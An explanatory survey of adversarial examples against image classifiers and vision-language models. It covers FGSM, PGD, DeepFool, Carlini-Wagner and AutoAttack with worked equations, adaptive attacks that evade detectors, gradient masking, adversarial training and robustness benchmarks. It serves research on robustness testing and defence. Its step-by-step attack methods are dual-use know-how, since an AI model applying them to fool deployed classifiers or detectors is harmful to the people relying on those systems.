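# Adversarial inputs to image classifiers: why small perturbations change predictions, and whether test criteria and activation checks can expose them

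## Image classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, whose numerical weights are adjusted during training on labelled pictures. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known of the effect in deep neural networks since 2013, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still count it among the major unsolved failures of machine learning.

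### From pixels to a label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue brightness. Software usually divides these numbers by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and writes them out as one long list, or vector. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so each picture is a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, commonly enter a network as 150,528 values.

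The network passes this vector through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero, which gives max(0, Wx + b). Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a network small enough to follow step by step. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a garment. The first layer slides 32 filters, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights, across the picture and produces 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 activations. A pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block. The next layer has 64 filters and produces 12,544 activations, which pooling reduces to 3,136. A final layer combines these into ten numbers, one for each type of garment.

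Those ten numbers are the class scores, or logits, and they may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three classes, logits of 3, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and truck would become probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, and papers often call that probability the network's confidence.

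The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. If those classes are "cat" and "dog", the "cat" logit is higher on one side of the boundary and the "dog" logit is higher on the other. The logits change gradually as the image changes, but the label flips as soon as the image crosses the boundary. For CIFAR-10, the boundary is a surface in 3,072 dimensions. Textbooks draw it as a line between two clouds of dots, which leaves out nearly all the directions in which an image can move towards it.

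### What counts as a small change

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, and y for the correct label. A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length as x, and the altered picture x + δ is an adversarial input if

f(x) = y,  f(x + δ) ≠ y,  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where every value of x + δ must still lie between 0 and 1. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture really shows, so that y remains the right answer for x + δ. Usage varies a little. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, some papers drop the first condition and count any change of label, even when the original label was wrong. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker picks the label in advance.

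The bars around δ stand for a norm, which measures a vector's size. Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 values in an image change at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. If every value moves the full 8 steps, the L2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The usual L2 budget is much smaller, at 0.5. Spread evenly, it allows each value only about 2.3 steps. But L2 sets no separate limit on any one value, so an attacker could also move 254 values by 8 steps each, or a single value by 127 steps, and leave the rest unchanged.

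Neither norm measures what a person would notice, and real attackers have no reason to stay within limits set by either. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because the budgets are precise enough to test against, and because a network that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

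### The discovery

Attacks of this general kind predate deep learning. NIST traces them to 2004 work on spam filters and to theoretical work from 1988. In 2013, two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples".

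The researchers had expected a network that does well on unseen pictures to be stable around each of them, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. They tested this by searching for the smallest L2 change that would produce a label they chose. The search succeeded for every picture and network they tried. With AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet classifier of the time, they altered pictures of various subjects so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps.

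Whether a perturbation fools a classifier depends on its direction as well as its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations of around 0.06 per pixel were enough to reduce networks to 0% accuracy. The paper that reports this result also shows digits under random noise of size 1, more than fifteen times as large. The classifier still got 51% of them right, although a person can hardly read them.

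The most widely reproduced example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a pattern that looks like coloured static and changes no value by more than 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A change of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers, so the change was about as small as the file format can record. The wrong answer also had much higher confidence than the right one, so a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would not have caught the error.

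Later systems that combine vision with language have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the image inputs of two such models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both models answered questions about the images less accurately as the perturbation budget grew.

### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network has its own accidental weak spots, left over from its particular training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. Each network mislabelled about 2% of clean test images. They then built adversarial versions of the test images for each network and fed them to the other two.

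Networks trained on none of the attacked network's images mislabelled 5.1% to 8.2% of these inputs. Random noise of the same size produced errors of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly above the ordinary rate. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate between networks trained on different halves of the data to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The perturbations therefore transfer across training sets, though much less effectively than they work in a direct attack. Between the two networks trained on the same half, the enlarged perturbations caused errors 96% to 98% of the time.

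Different networks also tend to give an adversarial input the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial inputs using a deep network and tested them on a much simpler classifier with no hidden layers. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Independent errors would not agree this often, so any explanation of why adversarial inputs exist has to account for this agreement.

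### What the attacker knows

Transfer lets people attack networks they cannot inspect. Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the network. A white-box attacker has full access to the network's structure and weights, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel value would affect the result. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the outputs, which may include probabilities or only labels. Labels alone are enough for an attack, and according to NIST, recent methods that use them typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the weights.

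OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains why hiding a network's output probabilities does little to protect it. A service that returns only labels still mislabels the same pictures, although the attacker has less information for finding them. The attacker can train a substitute network on the returned labels, attack the substitute with full access, and rely on transfer. Fox and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which adversarial pictures misled commercial chatbots with secret weights, with success rates from 22% for Google's Bard to 86% for ERNIE Bot.

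A detector is a procedure that accepts or rejects each input before anyone acts on the label. An attacker may know every weight of the classifier without knowing that a detector is checking its activations. In a detector-aware attack, which most papers call an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and looks for a perturbation that both changes the label and passes the detector. Carlini and colleagues argue that every evaluation should assume such an attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. In their view, success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and gives no reason to expect success against a better-informed one.

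### Measuring classifiers and detectors

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't test every perturbation, and random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might change the labels of some of those images, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

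Further attacks can lower the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, but a further attack reduced this to 73.10%, putting it behind another network at 73.71%.

Ordinary training gives no protection by this measure. A standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy. Training on adversarial inputs raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard and found 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50% clean accuracy, partly because the robust networks use weaker designs. Compared with ordinary networks of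 the same or a similar design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

Detectors need other measures because they can miss adversarial inputs or flag clean ones. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Most detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. A low false-positive rate matters more when attacks are rare. If 10 pictures in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 9 of them and flag about 100 clean pictures.

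The ROC curve plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still be useless at low false-positive rates. Suppose 5% of clean pictures score above every adversarial input and the other 95% score below every one. The ROC-AUC is 95%, but the detector catches no adversarial inputs at any threshold with a false-positive rate under 5%.

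### Two uses for activations

A classifier's label is the final result of a long calculation. Durgule's small network computes more than 37,000 activations before it produces its ten logits. Two lines of research have tried to use activations like these.

One method, the coverage criterion, assesses a *set* of test pictures before deployment. It adapts an idea from software engineering, where developers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests execute, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs. For a network, the criterion scores how much of the internal behaviour the test pictures have exercised. Developers are meant to treat a low score as a sign that their tests are too narrow. The score is useful only if sets with higher scores expose more failures.

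An activation check judges a single picture at run time. It records the picture's activation trace, which lists the activations in a chosen set of neurons, and a detector compares that trace with what clean pictures normally produce. The person who made the picture may be trying to get past the check, a difficulty that developers scoring their own test set do not face.

Both uses depend on what activations mean, which Szegedy and colleagues examined in their 2013 paper. They collected the pictures that most strongly activated a single neuron and found that these shared some visible feature, such as a round stroke in a handwritten digit. They then did the same for random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and those pictures had just as much in common. They concluded that the information lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons, which is a problem for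 any method that checks off neurons one at a time.

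## How label-changing perturbations are found and measured

An attacker who has a network's weights can set up the search for an adversarial input as an optimisation problem in two ways. The first is to limit the size of the perturbation and look for the most damaging change within that limit, as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent do. The second is to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, as Szegedy's group did in 2013 and as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack do. AutoAttack, the standard test today, combines attacks of both types.

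Nearly all of these methods use the gradient of a loss. The loss L measures how wrong the network is on a picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 70.5% means a loss of 0.35 and a probability of 10% means a loss of 2.30. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Software computes all the entries together in one backward pass through the network. An attack changes the picture to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses the same technique to lower the loss by changing the weights on fixed pictures.

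### A picture with two pixels

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, a and b, and a classifier computes the score

s = 3a − 4b + 0.1

and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the picture (0.5, 0.3) the score is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the answer is "cat". The decision boundary is the line on which s = 0.

The gradient of the score is (3, −4), so the score falls if a decreases or b increases. The shortest path to the boundary runs opposite to the gradient, and the score drops by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance along it. The L2 distance to the boundary is therefore 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, and the path ends at (0.452, 0.364).

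Under the L-infinity norm, both values can change by the full budget ε at once. Lowering a by ε and raising b by ε reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the smallest budget that reaches the boundary is 0.4 / 7, or about 0.057. A step of 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.36) and a score of 1.32 − 1.44 + 0.1 = −0.02, which changes the label to "dog". The other three ways of moving both pixels by 0.06 do not change the label. With thousands of pixels, the harmful combination is so rare that random noise almost never produces it.

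With a budget of 0.05, the score cannot fall below 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, so no perturbation of that size changes the label. This proof works because the score is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, and the five methods handle this in different ways.

### Attacks with a fixed budget

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, in the paper with the panda picture. It takes a single step:

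x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM maximises a linear approximation of the loss within a fixed budget.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation is exact. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. One step of the same size made an ordinary deeper network, trained on all ten digits, mislabel 89.4% of the pictures with an average confidence of 97.6%.

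Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. With an L-infinity budget this is simple: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.

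On the two-pixel picture, with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.06, the score goes from 0.4 to 0.26, then 0.12, then −0.02. A fourth step would move the picture to (0.42, 0.38), which is outside the budget, so the projection would return it to (0.44, 0.36).

A real network's loss has many local peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. Users usually run it from several random points within the budget and keep any result that changes the label. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at points far from each other, but the final losses for a given picture were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

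### Attacks that minimise the change

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how far a picture is from the nearest decision boundary, quickly enough for large networks. Their method treats the network as linear around the current point and applies the distance calculation from the two-pixel example. Write z_k for the logit of class k and z_y for the logit of the original label. For every other class k, DeepFool computes

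w_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y and distance_k = |z_k − z_y| / ‖w_k‖₂

It picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and moves the picture straight towards that boundary:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ( |z_k − z_y| / ‖w_k‖₂² ) · w_k

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the procedure as repeating these steps from each new point until the label changes. On the two-pixel picture, the procedure takes one step, which lands exactly on the boundary at (0.452, 0.364). Implementations add a small extra push to cross it.

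DeepFool minimises the L2 length of the perturbation without a fixed budget, and uses that length to estimate the distance to the boundary. The attack is untargeted, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out, because the nearest boundary determines the wrong label. The estimate is not guaranteed to be the minimum distance. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the method as a heuristic that works very well in practice. A perturbation that changes the label proves that a boundary lies no farther away than the perturbation's length, but another boundary may be closer.

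Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a slower and more thorough search in 2016. It puts the size of the change and the demand for a wrong label into a single quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Here t is the label the attacker wants. The term g is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t. Once t leads by a margin of κ (kappa), g stops falling, so a larger lead does not lower the total any further. The constant c sets the weight of g relative to the size of the change. A standard optimiser lowers the total step by step, and a binary search looks for the smallest c at which the attack still succeeds.

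The two-pixel picture shows why c needs tuning. Suppose κ = 0 and the target is "dog", so that g equals the score while the score is positive. If the picture moves a distance d straight towards the boundary, the quantity to minimise is d² + c(0.4 − 5d), which is lowest at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.02, the search stops at d = 0.05, where the score is still 0.15 and the label hasn't changed. With c = 0.032, it reaches the boundary at d = 0.08, and with larger values of c it stops at the same point.

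Carlini and Wagner used logits instead of probabilities because when a network gives its answer a probability very close to 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, while the logits still respond to changes in the picture. Their formula is also easy to extend, and attackers who want to evade a detector as well add a term for its score.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to stop researchers from testing their own defences with badly tuned attacks. The user chooses the norm and the budget, and everything else is fixed in advance. Four attacks then try each picture:

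- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search aimed at one wrong label after another, with a loss that divides the gap between two logits by the spread among the top logits, so that a network cannot weaken the attack by multiplying all its logits by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation, much as DeepFool does, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget;
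- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all, but changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. In *RobustBench*, the software package behind the leaderboard of that name, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The network labelled 46 correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack left 29 correct, AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left 27, and adding a version with the logit-based loss left 26.

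Researchers still use older attacks alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, 20-step and 100-step PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable of them.

### Why a weak attack flatters a network

A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and weaker attacks can overstate that figure by more. If PGD had stopped after two of its three steps on the two-pixel picture, the score would have been 0.12 and the picture would have wrongly counted as robust at a budget of 0.06.

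Switching from PGD to AutoAttack often lowers the measured accuracy of networks trained to resist attacks by a few percentage points. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four robust ImageNet networks, each tested on the same 1,000 pictures at a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of them, a ResNet-101, had a robust accuracy of 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest network, a Swin-L, had 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

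Much larger errors occur when a defence disturbs the gradients without removing the adversarial inputs, which researchers call gradient masking. One such defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output then jumps as the picture changes, so the gradient is a poor guide for finding adversarial inputs. RobustBench lists this defence's accuracy as 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 extra runs of Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Another entry adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when the testers also tried adversarial inputs built against the original network.

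For this reason, the leaderboard accepts only networks whose gradients are generally not zero, that always give the same output for the same picture, and that do not run an optimisation while classifying. In the experience of Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard ranks each network by its lowest accuracy under any attack.

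Faults in the attack software can have the same effect. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that some of these have bugs that weaken the attack. They add that comparisons rarely hold every attack to the same computing budget.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses these attacks to produce more robust networks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

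min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation of each picture that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is training, which looks for weights that keep the resulting loss low. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the software runs PGD against the current weights, often for ten steps, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed pictures their correct labels. With ten attack steps, every update needs ten extra gradient calculations, so the method takes much more computation than ordinary training.

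Even when adversarial training reaches a low loss, some perturbation within the budget may still change the predicted label of a training picture, because PGD finds a high value of the loss that may not be the maximum. If the inner maximum were exact, a sufficiently low loss would rule out such perturbations.

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation in 2014, with FGSM as the inner attack and half the weight on clean pictures. The error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, a network may learn to resist a one-step attack and still fail against attacks that take several steps. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only label clean pictures. Their result has held up fairly well, as the leaderboard lists the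 paper at 44.04%.

Solving the inner problem can also miss a label-changing perturbation, because the perturbation with the highest loss need not change the label. Suppose one perturbation gives a probability of 40% to the correct label and 30% to each of two others. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92, and the predicted label is still correct. Another perturbation gives 45% to the correct label and 55% to a single wrong one, so the predicted label is wrong although the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation.

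*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a method called BETA, which directly optimizes the gap between the correct logit and a wrong one. In standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then declines. With BETA, the final network's robust accuracy was about as high as the best reached earlier in training.

### What the path of an attack reveals

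Published scores normally record only whether PGD succeeded. Durgule examined whether its intermediate steps also contain useful information about robustness. The experiment used three versions of the small clothing classifier, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. These budgets are far larger than those for CIFAR-10, as is usual for simple greyscale images. The robust accuracies come from PGD with 20 steps and three random starts.

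| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1 loses almost all its robustness when the budget doubles, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the budget is also reported.

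Durgule then recorded every step of a single PGD run on 3,000 correctly labelled pictures per network, and compared the loss at each step, the agreement between the directions of successive gradients, and the step at which the label first changed. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440. But their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 are almost 60 points apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong networks from weak ones.

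The comparison does not support that conclusion well. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and at that budget the two networks are about equally robust, so similar losses are expected. The result for gradient directions is more convincing. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, early agreement averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the other. Since the two networks have similar robust accuracies at this budget, a steady attack path does not indicate whether a network is robust.

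In Durgule's view, the step of first failure separated the three networks most clearly. Part of that separation is built into the measure, since the share of pictures that survive all 20 steps is itself a form of robust accuracy. But the measure also shows how the length of an attack affects the score. The ordinary network typically failed after the first step, so even a very short attack would have revealed its weakness. In the network trained at 0.1, some pictures kept their labels for many steps before failing, and they would have been counted as robust under a shorter attack.

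### The best scores so far

The table lists the most robust network in each of the leaderboard's four categories for small perturbations. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity figures come from RobustBench, and the others come from the package maintained by Croce and colleagues. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Pictures and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
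| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network mislabels about a quarter of images under attack, compared with roughly 6% of clean images. On ImageNet, with half the L-infinity budget, the error rate under attack is about 40%.

These scores depend on how hard the testers have tried to find perturbations that change the label. Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, and a method called MeanSparse leads all four categories, with 62.12% on ImageNet. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average, which blocks small variations and also interferes with the gradient. Croce and colleagues list the same ImageNet network at 58.92%, behind two others, and don't rank MeanSparse first in the other three categories either.

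Progress on CIFAR-10 has come partly from using far more training data. Mądry's method scored 44.04%. A network trained with 50 million additional synthetic pictures reached 70.69% in 2023, and a larger network trained with 300 million, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set, reached 73.71% in 2024. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, as Bunzel notes, so later improvements may be missing.

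High robust accuracy also does not guarantee high accuracy under other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across a wider range of corruptions.

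Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures built to divide it from another. This is weak evidence against the classifiers, because the two always gave opposite answers and their agreement with people therefore had to average 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so robustness to small perturbations had not made these networks judge pictures as people do.

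### Models that answer questions about pictures

PGD also works on vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Such a model converts the picture into vectors that its language component processes along with the words, so an attacker with the weights can trace the gradient from the answer back to the pixels. Testers measure how often the model's answers match those that people gave, because there is no fixed list of labels.

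Fox and colleagues attacked LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision with untargeted PGD and tested them on a standard set of questions about photographs. Llama started with lower accuracy on clean pictures but lost less of it under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Fox and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy on clean pictures does not predict robustness, and suggest that differences in design and training may explain the gap. The two models differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot isolate which difference matters. Llama also had less accuracy to lose because it started lower.

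The two models have public weights and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results do not measure the robust accuracy of the much more capable systems of 2026.

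## Why a small change per pixel is enough

A classifier adds up the effects of changes to thousands of pixels, so changing each one by a few brightness steps can be enough to alter its prediction. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain adversarial inputs. Later researchers asked whether having thousands of input dimensions makes such failures unavoidable for any classifier.

### Thousands of small changes that add up

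Take a classifier that scores a CIFAR-10 picture with a weighted sum of its 3,072 values, and suppose that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Every term then pushes the score the same way, by about 0.0016, and the total shift is

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

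In the earlier softmax example, the "cat" logit is 3 and the "dog" logit is 2. If the score is the gap between them, lowering it by just over 1 is enough to change the label.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down. About half the terms raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of √n, which gives a typical shift of

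√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

The two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, but the aligned one has 55 times the effect. In general, if each of n values changes by ε and the weights have size m, the aligned shift is εmn and the typical random shift is εm√n, so their ratio is √n.

Real weights differ in size, so under an L-infinity budget the aligned shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Its ratio to the typical shift from a random perturbation is somewhat below √n (about 0.8√n if the weights follow a bell curve). Under an L2 budget the ratio is √n for any weights, because a random step typically has only 1/√n of its length along the weight vector. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, √n is about 388.

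Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks inherit this weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, such as the function max(0, x), which are easier to train. Near a given picture, such a network behaves much like a weighted sum with the gradient as its weights, and the fast gradient sign method shifts each pixel according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the ten logits of a digit classifier changed in long straight segments along that direction, and that the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of step sizes.

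On this account, adversarial inputs fill broad regions rather than the scattered, tiny pockets of an older idea. This helps explain transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also fools another. The perturbation only has to point roughly along the second network's gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier.

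### Why random noise misses the failure

In the example with equal weights, random signs would produce even a tenth of the attacker's shift less than once in 50 million tries. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose that a picture with n values lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and that a tester adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around the picture, where r is at least d. The probability that the noisy picture crosses the boundary is at most

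½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072 and noise five times as long as the shortest attack, this is about 3 in 10²⁸. For noise ten times as long, it is about 1 in 10 million. The noise has a fair chance of crossing only when r approaches d√n, which is 55 times the length of the shortest attack.

The researchers compared this with real networks. They trained a separate network to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, attacked the test pictures along the gradient, and recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each picture that the attack had fooled. Across nine of the pairs, the attack fooled a median of 90% of correctly labelled pictures. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack's changed the label of only 0.17% of the fooled pictures at least once in the 2,000 tries. The share rose to 2.6% at five times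 the length and 41% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's changed the label of 2.5% and 1.4% of the fooled pictures.

These results match the theorem's prediction in direction but not in size. With a flat boundary, 2,000 tries at ten times the attack's length should expose at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, far below the 41% observed. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single direction, so the boundary may be much closer than the recorded distance. Curved boundaries could also contribute. Even so, a tester who relied on moderate noise would have judged these networks stable.

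Adding random noise during training also gives little protection against adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on pictures with a random +ε or −ε added to every value, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign inputs, only about three percentage points fewer than after ordinary training. When Sutton and colleagues added noise while training their CIFAR-10 networks, it hardly reduced the share of vulnerable pictures, and large amounts lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

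They also give a model in which a classifier is accurate and stable under random noise but vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary is flat and midway between the centres. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies very close to any flat slice through its centre. Their bounds therefore guarantee that the classifier labels at least 98.9% of points correctly, even though the centres are so close. A well-chosen change of length 0.1 gives at least 98.9% of points the wrong label, while random changes up to that length cause a wrong label at most about 4% of the time.

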